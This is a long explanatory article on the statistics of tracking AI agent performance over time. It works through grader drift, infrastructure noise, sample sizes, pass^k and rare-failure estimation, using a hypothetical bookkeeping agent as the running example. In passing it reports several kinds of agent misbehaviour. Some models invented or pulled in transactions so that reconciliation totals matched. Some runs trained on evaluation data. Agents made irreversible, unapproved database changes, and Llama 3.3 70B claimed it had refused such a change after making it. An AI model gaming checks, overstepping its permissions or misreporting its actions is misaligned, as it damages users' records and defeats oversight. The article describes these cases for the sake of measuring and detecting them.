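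A pass-or-fail record can miss this kind of decline. A Hacker News discussion mirrored on frontpage quotes Penrose's page on how the confused models kept passing the reconciliation checks. They could pass by inventing transactions or pulling in unrelated ones until the totals matched. A company that checks only the totals could see twelve passes while its books got steadily worse.

Some newer benchmarks prevent errors from carrying over between tasks. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes tasks each set in a separate fictional company, frozen at its month-end close. The results are therefore easier to treat as independent, but a high score doesn't show whether an agent can keep one set of books in order for a year.

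### Harder months

An agent can pass fewer closes than before, even if it is just as good at each kind, because more of them are difficult. Suppose it passes 95% of ordinary closes and 65% of those with complications such as a new bank account or an acquisition. Its expected success rate is 90% in a year when two of the twelve closes are complicated, and 80% in a year when six are.

Quarter-end closes may be harder because they involve extra reports and adjustments, so they can distort comparisons between periods shorter than a year. For example, the four closes from December to March include two quarter ends, while the four from April to July include only one. Quarter ends can't explain a fall between two full years, since each year contains four of them.

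Batches of test tasks can differ in the same way if a team draws new tasks each time. An article in CFO by a developer of a 2026 accounting benchmark reports that models with reasonable scores on conceptual questions often did badly on bank reconciliation and month-end close tasks. The same agent would therefore probably score lower on a second batch with more reconciliations. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) discusses the general question of whether a model that scores higher on a benchmark is better or was just lucky in the choice of questions.

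The most direct check is to save the inputs to each close and run the current agent on last year's months. If it still passes them at about last year's rate, harder months become a more likely explanation for this year's worse results. The saved inputs must include the ledger as it stood then and exclude the finished accounts, which contain the answers. If the company hasn't kept the inputs, it can sort past closes by difficulty and compare results among similar ones. The sorting should use facts known before each close, such as the number of transactions, because an analyst who has seen the results may be tempted to call every failed month hard. Sorting twelve closes leaves only a few in each group, so this check is much weaker than rerunning them.

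### A stricter grader

A fall from 11 passes to 9 could also come from a change in the checker, even if the agent hasn't changed. A human reviewer may become stricter after finding a serious mistake. If a language model does the grading, its provider can replace it or someone can edit its instructions.

Keeping old outputs lets evaluators separate these causes. In Li's method, the current grader regularly rescores a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. Because the items and labels never change, any shift in the gap between the grader's scores and the human labels must come from the grader. Li tested this with two real changes. When one version of Google's Gemini replaced another as the grader without notice, the method identified a grader change in all 60 runs. When stricter grading instructions lowered the scores, it attributed the drop to the grader in 110 of 120 runs on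 the first set of texts and in all 240 runs on a set of summaries.

For the bookkeeping agent, the company can give the current grader all 24 closes in random order, with the dates removed where possible. If the grader now passes only 9 of year one's closes and still passes 9 of year two's, stricter grading accounts for the whole apparent decline. If it still passes 11 and 9, the grader probably isn't the explanation. But twelve old closes are a small sample, and a grader that had started to fail a tenth of the closes it used to pass would still pass all 11 of year one's successes 31% of the time. Adding saved test runs with human verdicts, especially borderline ones, would make a change in the grader easier to detect.

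Finding that the grader changed doesn't prove that the agent stayed the same, because both can change at once. Li's method attributes the change to the grader whenever both of its alarms go off close together, so it can miss a real decline in the agent at the same time. Regrading both years by a single standard avoids this problem, because any remaining difference can't come from a change of standard.

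Graders also make mistakes when nothing about them has changed. Mercor reports that its AI grader agrees with expert graders 97% of the time. If a grader judged 3% of whole closes wrongly, a year of twelve monthly closes would have about a 30% chance of including at least one wrong verdict. A company that sees only two more failures than last year should have a person reread the failed closes before it runs any statistics.

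### Changes in the computers and services

An agent can also fail because a program runs out of memory or a service takes too long to respond. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model, with the same surrounding program and tasks, under six different limits on computing resources. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which agents complete by typing commands. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of tasks to fail under the strictest limits and 0.5% with no limits. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without limits.

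Crashes explain only part of that difference. When the engineers raised the resource limits to three times the recommended level, infrastructure errors fell to 2.1%, but the success rate changed by no more than chance would explain. Most of the crashed tasks would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the success rate rose faster than the errors fell, because the agents could use methods that needed more memory, such as installing large software packages. In a second experiment, on 227 SWE-bench problems, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, so the size of the effect depends on the task.

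For the bookkeeping agent, the equivalent might be a slower connection to the accounting system or a new limit on run time. The company can check its logs for timeouts, killed processes and failed calls to other programs, then rerun the failed closes several times with last year's settings. It should rerun some of the successful closes too, because rerunning only the failures would make almost any change look like an improvement. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, though it had not measured this formally, and it suggests running tests at several times and on several days.

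Removing crashed runs from the count can create a new bias. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's evaluations of its o3 and o4-mini models covered only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure failures. If a model solved 334 of those 477 and would have failed the other 23, leaving out the 23 would raise its score from 67% to 70%. The effect is larger with twelve runs, where dropping one crashed close raises the score from 9 out of 12 (75%) to 9 out of 11 (82%). The company has to apply the same rule for crashes to both years.

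The software around the model can also change, which may make the agent itself worse. Anthropic investigated complaints in March and April 2026 that its coding agent, Claude Code, had become worse, and traced them to a changed default setting, a bug and a new instruction to be less wordy. At first, the company found it hard to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. According to InfoQ (2026), the bug appeared only in stale sessions, many staff were using different versions of the product, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from the new instruction. For an agent that runs once a month, a drop of 3 percentage points in the success rate would cause about one extra failure every three years.

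## How many runs it takes to detect a decline

Even if the company has ruled out a stricter grader, harder months and failing servers, it still needs to know how likely its yearly comparison is to detect a real decline. Statisticians call this probability the power of the test. Power always refers to a decline of a particular size, because large declines are easier to detect than small ones.

### Power with twelve runs a year

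Suppose the agent's true success rate fell from 11/12 (92%) to 9/12 (75%), and the company applies a one-sided Fisher's exact test at the 5% level. The test gives a significant result only for certain pairs of success counts, and the binomial formula gives the chance of each.

| Successes in year one | Chance | Successes needed in year two | Chance | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 35.2% | 8 or fewer | 35.1% | 12.4% |
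| 11 | 38.4% | 6 or fewer | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 19.2% | 5 or fewer | 1.4% | 0.3% |

Lower counts in year one add almost nothing to the chance of detecting this decline, which comes mostly from a perfect first year. The power is therefore about 15%, so the company would miss the decline about 85% of the time. Barnard's less cautious test has a power of about 28%.

Researchers usually aim for a power of 80%. With twelve runs a year and Fisher's test, the true rate would have to fall from 92% to about 42% for the company to have that chance of detecting it.

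### The sample-size formula

Planning a comparison usually means choosing the power and calculating how many runs it requires. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true rates in the two periods, p̄ their average and n the number of runs in each period. If the true rate had not changed, the difference between the two observed rates would have a standard deviation of √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level calls the difference significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard deviations.

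After a real fall, the observed difference averages p₁ − p₂, with a standard deviation of √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n). It will exceed the threshold 80% of the time if the threshold lies 0.84 of these standard deviations below that average. Solving for n gives:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 11/12 to 9/12, the first square root is 0.527 and the second is 0.514, so the bracket comes to 1.465. Dividing by the difference of 1/6 and squaring gives 77.3, which rounds up to 78 runs in each period.

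| Fall in the true rate | Runs per period, two-sided | Runs per period, one-sided | Years of monthly runs on each side, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% to 50% | 18 | 14 | 1.5 |
| 92% to 75% | 78 | 61 | 6.5 |
| 90% to 80% | 199 | 157 | 17 |
| 95% to 90% | 435 | 343 | 36 |

A fall from 95% to 90% doubles the number of failed closes, but detecting it reliably would take 36 years of monthly runs before the fall and 36 after. The formula relies on the normal approximation, and a standard correction for Fisher's more conservative test raises the 78 runs to about 89. Dependence between months also raises the number, to about 150 runs on each side with the four-month groups and correlation of 0.3 used earlier.

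Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem for monthly work. Over six and a half years the provider would replace the model several times, and the company would probably change its accounting software too. The 78 runs would then measure the average performance of many different agents.

Current practice in AI evaluation owes much to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set that nobody sees. A score then contains noise from the choice of questions as well as noise from the model's varying answers to each one. His sample-size formula keeps the two apart:

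n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

The two z values are the 1.96 and 0.84 used above, and δ is the difference to detect. The term ω² measures how much the gap between the two versions' true success rates varies from question to question. For versions A and B, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of repeated answers to the same question, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question. With one attempt at each of two unrelated sets of closes, the terms in brackets sum to 0.264, the total variance of two pass-or-fail results. The formula then gives 75 runs per period, slightly fewer than 78 because it doesn't use the pooled rate to set the threshold.

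In Miller's example, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions, and he suggests new tests should have at least 1,000. But that example assumes no variation between repeated answers to the same question. If answers vary as much as he assumes in another example, and each question is answered once, the same calculation gives about 3,900 questions.

Related questions increase the sample size needed, as related months do. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large once he allowed for the shared passages. The test would need about nine times as many questions to reach the precision calculated without that allowance.

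### Designs that need fewer runs

A one-sided test reduces the requirement from 78 runs per period to 61, but the company then can't claim an improvement if the count goes up. If the company also raises the significance threshold to 20%, it needs only 28 runs per period, but the test would flag a decline in about one of every five comparisons where nothing had changed.

If the company knew the old success rate exactly, only the new results would contain noise, and 30 new runs would be enough for a two-sided test. But it has only year one's twelve closes to estimate the old rate from, and adding new runs doesn't make that estimate more precise. Suppose the company knew the new rate was exactly 75%. Year one's count would be significantly higher only if all twelve closes had passed, because an agent with a 75% success rate passes 11 or more of 12 closes 16% of the time. An agent with a true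 rate of 92% passes all twelve in only 35% of years, so the test's power could not exceed 35%.

Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed, depending on how many results change. If the new version fails 17% of the tasks that the old one passed and gains none, a paired test needs about 45 tasks. If the two versions' results are unrelated, it needs about 80, which is no fewer than two separate sets would need. This is because pairing reduces ω² in Miller's formula when the same tasks are hard for both versions, but leaves the variation between repeated attempts unchanged. Arawjo makes paired comparisons a guiding principle of the evalstats package for the same reason. A paired test can also be run before the end of the month, but its result applies to the company's live work only as far as the test tasks resemble that work.

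A graded score can save more runs, because a pass-or-fail result doesn't show by how much each run passed or failed. Suppose quality scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both years, and a close passes whenever its score exceeds a cutoff. A fall in the pass rate from 92% to 75% then means the average score dropped by 0.71 standard deviations. Detecting this drop from the scores takes 32 runs per period instead of 78.

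The September 2026 experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared a larger model with a smaller one from the same family, using 156 runs of each and both a graded score and a pass-or-fail measure. The average quality of the programs that followed the task's data rules differed by 7.1 standard errors. The larger model produced a usable program that followed those rules in 144 runs, and the smaller model did so in 150. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.22 for that difference, and detecting a true difference of that size with 80% power would take about 576 runs of each model. The graded score covers only the programs that followed the rules, so it can't replace the count of usable programs.

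The same problem limits graded scores for bookkeeping. An agent might get 99% of the entries right and still fail because of one wrong payment. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied methods that automatically rewrite an agent's instructions, stored notes or surrounding program and keep the versions that score best. In a preliminary analysis, a check on how agents ran verification commands had 13 to 57 times less evaluation noise than the final pass-or-fail verdict. But they warn that an agent that passes more of these checks on its steps doesn't necessarily complete more tasks.

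*Don't Pass@k* (2025) offers a Bayesian method for both kinds of score. It starts from a prior over the probabilities of all the possible grades. Evaluators add runs until the credible interval narrows to a width they chose beforehand. They declare a difference between two systems only when the intervals don't overlap. Requiring no overlap is stricter than an ordinary 5% test, and for two equally precise scores it needs about two-thirds more runs to reach the same 80% power.

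Setting the temperature to 0 usually doesn't give steadier results from the same number of runs. Miller advises against it, using the example of a model that answers true-or-false questions and whose chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. With one attempt per question, the variance is 1/4 at either temperature. Repeating the questions can reduce it to as little as 1/12 at the normal temperature, but has no effect at temperature 0.

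A lower temperature can also change the agent's ability. Using the simpler of their two scaffolds, Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of their software tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. The standard deviation between passes was 1.0 percentage point at both temperatures.

### Borrowing strength from related tasks

If the company's agent does twenty kinds of monthly work, the records of the other nineteen contain some information about the month-end close. A hierarchical model uses that information by estimating all the tasks together. It assumes that the true changes in their success rates come from a common distribution, which it estimates from all the records. It then pulls each task's own estimate towards the group average, more strongly for tasks with fewer runs.

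For the month-end close, the observed fall of 16.7 points has a standard error of about 14.8 points. Suppose the other nineteen tasks are equally noisy, their observed success rates fell by 15 points on average, and the true changes have a standard deviation of 5 points across tasks. The model then estimates that the close's success rate fell by about 15 points, with a 95% interval from 4 to 26. Newcombe's method, which used only the close's own results, gave an interval from a 46-point fall to a 15-point gain.

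If the other tasks fell by only 2 points on average, the same statistical model would estimate a 4-point fall for the month-end close, with an interval from a 7-point gain to a 15-point fall. That estimate is better if all twenty tasks depend on the same AI model and tools. It would be badly wrong if something, such as a new bank-statement format, had broken only the close, because the statistical model would treat most of a real decline as noise.

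The result also depends on how much the true changes differ between tasks. If the standard deviation of those changes were 15 points instead of 5, the interval in the first case would run from a 5-point gain to a 37-point fall. A company with twelve runs per task can't estimate this standard deviation precisely, so it should repeat the calculation with several values.

Hierarchical models can also prevent false confidence when the same people judge each system several times. Treating these repeated judgements as independent would make the estimates look more certain than they are, so *LearnLM* (2024), a report on Google's Gemini models for teaching, used hierarchical regressions to analyse a study of this kind.

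### Why a significant fall is exaggerated

Low power also makes significant results exaggerate the decline. With twelve runs a year, the smallest fall that is significant on Fisher's one-sided test is from 12 successes to 8, or 33 percentage points. If the true fall is 17 points, every significant result is therefore at least twice as large. The average significant result, weighted by probability, is a fall of 40 points, 2.4 times the true one. Barnard's test can detect a fall from 12 to 9, but its significant results still average 34 points.

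Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this factor the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of a significant estimate divided by the size of the true effect. They also define a Type S (for "sign") error as a significant estimate that points in the wrong direction. If estimates follow a bell curve, the significant ones from a study with 80% power are only 12% too large on average. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below 50%, and Type S errors become a problem when it falls below 10%. A true effect of one standard error gives 17% power, and the bookkeeping agent's assumed fall is only slightly larger, at 1.1 standard errors.

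A large sample doesn't prevent exaggeration if the effect is very small. Gelman and Carlin examine a survey of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48% for the other parents, a difference of 8 points with a p-value of 0.015. They expected any true difference to be well under 1 point, based on earlier research on birth ratios. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from this survey would overstate it about eightfold on average and have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction.

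Choosing the highest score causes the same distortion even without a significance test. Zeng and colleagues tested two methods that rewrite an agent's instructions over several rounds and keep versions based on their scores on a set of validation tasks. By those scores, the agents improved by 6.9 to 9.0 percentage points. When the researchers tested the same versions again, with eight attempts per task instead of one, the changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2.

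The figure of 78 runs assumes that the true fall is as large as the observed one. Gelman and Carlin warn against this assumption because early estimates that attract attention are usually too large. If the true fall were half the observed one, from 92% to 83%, the company would need 247 runs per period to detect it, about three times as many.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend planning for the smallest difference that would change a decision. Gelman and Carlin object that this difference can be larger than the likely effect, which leads to studies that are too small. They prefer an estimate from outside evidence, such as other studies of similar changes. For a company deciding whether to replace its agent, the smallest important fall is still a sensible target, because a smaller one would not change its decision. Outside evidence matters more after a significant result, when it helps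 the company judge how much of the observed fall is likely to be real.

Gelman writes in *More on my paper with John Carlin* (2016) that he wouldn't normally use these tools directly, because he doesn't want to summarise data by statistical significance at all. Arawjo's package likewise puts the estimated difference and its interval ahead of the p-value. The interval shows the range of declines that remain possible after twelve runs, though it doesn't make those runs more informative.

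### What measured agents have required

Three experiments in 2026 measured how much agents' results vary and calculated how many runs are needed to compare agents. All three used essentially the same formula, which for 80% power and a two-sided 5% test simplifies to about 16 × (standard deviation of one run / difference to detect)². A pass-or-fail close has a standard deviation of about 36 points, averaged over the two years, so detecting a 17-point fall takes roughly 76 runs per period. The experiments' run counts can't be compared directly because a "run" is a different amount of work in each.

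| Source | What one run is | Difference to detect | Runs needed on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping example | One monthly close | 17 points | 78 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | One pass over all 500 software tasks | 2 points | 9 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | One pass over all 500 software tasks | 1 point | 36 |
| Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka | One agent session on one machine-learning task | 0.0067 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 39 |
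| Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka | One agent session on one machine-learning task | 0.0039 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 113 |
| Zeng and colleagues | One complete rewriting process, followed by one test of the resulting agent | 3.4 points | 5 to 23 |
| Zeng and colleagues | One complete rewriting process, followed by one test of the resulting agent | 1.2 points | 33 to 181 |

Bjarnason and colleagues' figure of nine runs therefore means 4,500 task attempts per agent, and 36 runs means 18,000. Both figures assume a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the median in their data. Detecting a 1-point difference would take eight runs at the lowest standard deviation they observed, 0.7 points, and 51 runs at the highest, 1.8 points.

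Their table lists a single pass as enough when the difference is large and the noise is low. That holds only if the team already knows how much its scores vary, since one pass gives no measure of variation. The calculation also covers only noise from repeating the same 500 tasks, so it gives the number of passes needed to establish which agent is better on those tasks. A claim about software work in general would have to account for the choice of tasks as well, as Miller's formula does.

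In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, each run began with a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. The agent could try up to 40 changes. The researchers then scored its final program on a million flights it had never seen. The score, called AUC, is the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Each of the six pairings of agent and model was run 52 times. The median standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' average scores. This explains why three-run comparisons so often favoured the weaker pairing.

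Detecting the widest gap between agents would take 39 runs on one model and 113 on the other. The researchers chose these gaps after seeing the results, which they acknowledge makes the required numbers of runs look lower than they should. Detecting the larger model's advantage of 0.0091 would take about 21 runs of each model.

Unusual runs can also increase the number of runs needed. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest scores. Removing them reduced the median standard deviation from 0.0133 to 0.0107, which by the formula reduces the number of runs needed by about 35%. For the bookkeeping agent, the equivalent would be to check for invented transactions before counting a close as a success.

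A few runs give little evidence about which of two agents is better, but they can still improve the result of one job. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka kept the best program that followed the rules out of three attempts, its median score was 0.0081 higher than that of a single attempt. A company could similarly run one month's close three times and keep the best set of accounts, if it had a reliable way to judge them.

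Zeng and colleagues carried out 1,030 rewriting processes with seven methods across four benchmarks. One rewriting process on Terminal-Bench used about 43 million tokens, not counting the tests of the finished agent on 53 tasks. The 3.4 points in the table is the median lead over the strongest competitor in 171 results from nine papers that proposed such methods. None of those results included an estimate of its variation, and only six were averages of more than one run. When the researchers simulated choosing the best of four methods from one run of each on Terminal-Bench, they picked the right one 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

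Their measurements also show when repeated testing helps. A method's score varies partly because tests of the same finished agent give different results, and partly because each rewriting process produces a better or worse agent. Testing each finished agent many times removes only the first kind of variation. On Terminal-Bench, it would cut the number of runs needed to detect a 3.4-point difference from 23 to about 3, because most of the variation came from the tests. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the number needed would fall only from 19 to about 9, because the finished agents differed more.

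## Sizing an evaluation set for a rare task

The month-end close is a rare task. It happens only twelve times a year, so detecting a fall from 92% to 75%, which takes 78 closes before the fall and 78 after it, would take thirteen years of live work. The company can collect runs faster by also running the agent on closes other than this month's, perhaps a hundred in a week. Rare failures are a separate problem, because their rate per close doesn't depend on how often the company closes its books. If the agent pays a supplier twice in one close out of a thousand, the error would probably not appear in a hundred runs.

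### Running the close without waiting for the month to end

The simplest method is to replay past months. The company saves everything the agent had at the start of each close and gives the agent a fresh copy for every test run. The copies must be separate from the live accounts, and nothing one run writes may carry over to the next.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment called Thinkingbox that works this way. It covers 507 office tasks, such as refunds, insurance claims and IT access requests. Before each attempt, the software restores the task's original database and opens a separate session. Afterwards it compares the final database with the correct one and counts any wrong, missing or extra change as a failure. In 81% of the failed attempts by twelve models, the agent had ended the conversation normally and changed at least one record,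 so it seemed to have finished the job. A company should likewise grade a replayed close by comparing the whole ledger with an accountant's version.

Replays are too easy if the answers leak. Removing the finished accounts isn't always enough, because the correct balances also appear as the next month's opening balances and perhaps in notes the agent kept from earlier runs. Developers can also leak answers by rewriting the agent's instructions after watching it fail on the same months. The company should clear the agent's memory before each run and keep some months that the developers never see. Replays also don't test how the agent handles changed conditions. An agent might pass all of last year's closes and then fail when the bank changes its statement format.

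Two years of closes provide only 24 replays, but the company can build variants of them. Someone changes a detail of a saved month that also varies in practice, such as a date format or the timing of a refund, and an accountant works out the correct result. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) tested an agent on this kind of variation at an aerospace manufacturer. The agent had to prepare load data for a structural analysis, and the input differed in format, units, naming and method from what a conventional script is written to handle. The agent's results were correct in all ten repeated runs.

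Variants can be unrealistic because their designers include only the problems they have thought of, and may make those problems clearer than real ones. The simulated customers in Thinkingbox, for example, always cooperate and never change their goals, unlike some real customers. A variant can also be accidentally impossible to complete. Li and colleagues ran every task before accepting it and removed those with broken tools, ambiguous goals or results that no check could verify.

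Live results give a rough check on whether the variants are realistic. Suppose the agent passes 95% of the variants but has passed only 20 of its 24 live closes. An agent with a true success rate of 95% would do that badly only 3% of the time, so the variants are probably too easy.

### Testing more of the difficult months

If only two closes a year involve a complication such as an acquisition, a test set with the same mix would contain few of them. The company can include more and then correct for it. Suppose it tests 30 ordinary closes and 30 complicated ones, and the agent passes 28 of the ordinary closes (93%) and 20 of the complicated ones (67%). The raw success rate is 48 out of 60, or 80%, which is too low because half of the test closes were complicated. Weighting each type by its real frequency gives:

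(10/12 × 93%) + (2/12 × 67%) = 89%

This estimate has a standard error of 4.1 percentage points. With the real mix of 50 ordinary closes and 10 complicated ones, the standard error would be 3.9 points, so oversampling barely reduces overall precision. Oversampling also lowers the standard error for complicated closes alone from 15 points to 9.

But the weights will be wrong if the mix of months changes, and reweighting can't account for a type of month that the test set doesn't contain.

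### What a clean record shows

If each run fails with probability p, then n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

An agent that fails 10% of its monthly closes has a 72% chance of failing at least once in a year. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance is 11%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the company would need 29 runs at a failure rate of 10%, 299 runs at 1% and 2,995 runs at 0.1%.

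The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a clean record. Suppose the agent has passed all n runs. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

upper bound ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 passes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. The approximation is slightly too high for short records. For twelve passes it gives 25%, while the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/12), is 22%. After ten passes, the aerospace agent's failure rate on that task could still be as high as 26%.

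A company can also choose the success rate it wants to show and calculate how many runs that takes. The table gives the number of runs needed for 95% confidence, depending on how many failures the company allows.

| Success rate to show | No failures allowed | One failure allowed | Two failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Each number is the fewest runs for which an agent with exactly the stated success rate would pass the test no more than 5% of the time. For example, an agent with a 90% success rate has a 0.8% chance of no failures in 46 runs and a 4.0% chance of exactly one, so it would pass a test that allows one failure 4.8% of the time.

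Allowing failures takes more runs but makes a good agent more likely to pass. An agent with a true success rate of 98% has only a 56% chance of passing 29 runs in a row, compared with 77% for the 46-run test and 88% for the 61-run test. An agent with a true rate of 95% will probably fail whichever test is used, even though it is better than the required 90%. These tests are therefore suitable only for an agent that the company expects to be well above the required rate.

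The team also has to choose the test before the first run. Suppose it plans 29 runs, extends the test to 46 after a failure and then to 61 after a second one. An agent with a true success rate of 90% would pass at some stage about 9% of the time, not 5%.

These numbers apply only if each run uses a different close, drawn from months like those the company will face. If the agent passes 29 replays of last March's close, the company has shown only that it can handle that month.

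### More closes or more repeats?

Suppose a test set has T tasks and the agent attempts each one k times. The average success rate then has this variance:

variance = between-task variance / T + within-task variance / (T × k)

The between-task variance measures how much the true success rate, p, differs between tasks. The within-task variance measures how much repeated attempts at the same task vary, and equals the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks. More repeats shrink only the within-task term, so the company can shrink the between-task term only by adding tasks.

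Li and colleagues use this formula to calculate their standard errors. Their standard error for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 implies a between-task variance of about 0.13 and a within-task variance of about 0.10. If a company's 24 saved closes varied as much, repeat runs would have the following effect.

| Runs per close | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 9.8 points |
| 2 | 48 | 8.7 points |
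| 5 | 120 | 7.9 points |
| 20 | 480 | 7.5 points |
| No limit | No limit | 7.4 points |

After five runs per close, further repeats barely improve the estimate of the average. Testing 48 different closes once each would give a standard error of 6.9 points, lower than any number of repeats on 24 closes would give.

New closes usually cost more than repeats, because someone has to build each one and check the correct answer. For a fixed budget, the best number of repeats is:

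k = √(cost of a new task / cost of a run × within-task variance / between-task variance)

If a new close costs ten times as much as a run, this gives √(10 × 0.10/0.13) = 2.8, so the company should run each close about three times.

### Why one attempt per task is too few

Repeating tasks adds little to the estimate of the average, but without repeats the company can't tell which tasks the agent does reliably. Li and colleagues gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of the 507 tasks.

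| Model | Average success rate | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks failed all 20 times | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 | 334 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 | 129 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, but GPT-5.4 passed only 25% of the tasks every time, compared with 48% for Claude Opus 5. If GPT-5.4 had attempted each task once, it would have passed about 331, including about 203 that it failed at least once in 20 attempts. Some of this variation came from the simulated customers, whose wording also changed between attempts.

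Researchers measure this kind of reliability with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If the true success rate on a task is θ, pass^k for that task is θ^k, and a benchmark's pass^k is the average over its tasks. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts, so it rises as k increases, while pass^k falls.

If an agent has passed s of N attempts at a task, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is C(s, k)/C(N, k), the share of all sets of k attempts that contain only successes. Li and colleagues instead report (s/N)^k, because the unbiased estimate is zero whenever s is less than k, which makes it useless for comparing models on difficult tasks. Their estimate is too high on average. A task with 19 passes in 20 attempts gets a pass^20 of 0.95^20, or 36%, even though the agent failed once. Their formula gives GPT-5.4 a pass^20 of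 30.6%, but the model passed only 25.2% of tasks every time.

Pass^12 can overstate the chance of a clean year, because real closes differ from month to month. Suppose the agent always passes half the types of close and passes the other half 80% of the time. Its pass^12 is 53%, since it never fails the easy half. But if a year's twelve closes are drawn at random from both halves, the agent has only a 28% chance (0.9^12) of passing them all.

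One attempt per task is even less adequate for finding harmful mistakes. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) studied 2,128 runs by nine models on twenty customer-service and IT tasks in a simulated business system. Every run started from a fresh database, and the models made 8 to 32 attempts at each task in the main tests. A program compared the database before and after each run to look for damage, which Khurdi defines as an irreversible change outside the scope of the task. Examples include deleting an unrelated record and carrying out a change that still needed a board's approval.

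In the initial group of four models, 13 pairings of model and task caused damage at least once in eight runs. A single run of such a pairing would have shown no damage 80% of the time on average. In a second group of three models, whose tests Khurdi had planned in advance, the figure was 57.5%, but only five pairings had caused damage, fewer than the eight the plan required. The most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, caused damage on one task, in 5 of 32 runs. A single run would miss that problem 84% of the time, and it would take 18 runs to cut the chance of missing it to 5%.

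No pairing caused damage on every run, so no task was certain to reveal the problem in a single run. That doesn't prove such tasks are rare. For the five pairings in the second group, the exact upper bound on the share that always cause damage is 45% (the rule of three would give 60%).

Khurdi designed the tasks to make damage frequent but not certain, so the results don't show how often agents cause damage in ordinary work. The miss rates also leave out pairings whose damage was too rare to appear in the test, and a single run would miss that damage even more often.

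The experiment also supports checking the records rather than the agent's account. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made a change that needed approval but stated that it had refused. A grader that read only the transcript would have counted those runs as safe.

### Failures too rare to count

Measuring very rare failures with ordinary test runs takes an impractical number of runs. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) calculate that measuring the rate of a 1-in-100,000 failure to within about 10% would take around ten million samples. Statisticians have two main ways to reduce that number.

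Importance sampling makes the failure more common and then corrects for the change:

1. Build an altered version of the model that fails more often.
2. Generate outputs with the altered version and note which ones are failures.
3. Weight each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of outputs.

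Suppose a failure has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the altered model makes every way of failing 1,000 times as likely. A hundred outputs will then contain about ten failures, each with a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is 10 × 1/1,000 / 100, or 1 in 10,000, which is the true probability. The method becomes unreliable if the altered model makes some ways of failing much more likely than others. Most samples will then contain none of the less likely failures, and when one does appear, its much larger weight can dominate the estimate.

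Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the altered model by adjusting the original model's weights, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. In their main test, the rare event was a chosen token appearing in the output. For probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even including training. The estimates were still rough, with 95% of those based on 128 samples from the smaller model typically falling within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

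Those tests used models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters and outputs of at most 50 tokens, while an agent's run can contain many thousands. The weight of an output is the product of one ratio for each token, so small differences build up. If every ratio were 1.01, the weight would be 1.6 after 50 tokens and about 10^43 after 10,000. The method also needs access to the model's parameters, which a company that rents its model doesn't have.

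Multilevel splitting leaves the model unchanged and spends more of the runs on those that seem to be heading for a failure:

1. Start many runs and pause them all at a checkpoint.
2. Score each run by how close it seems to be to the failure.
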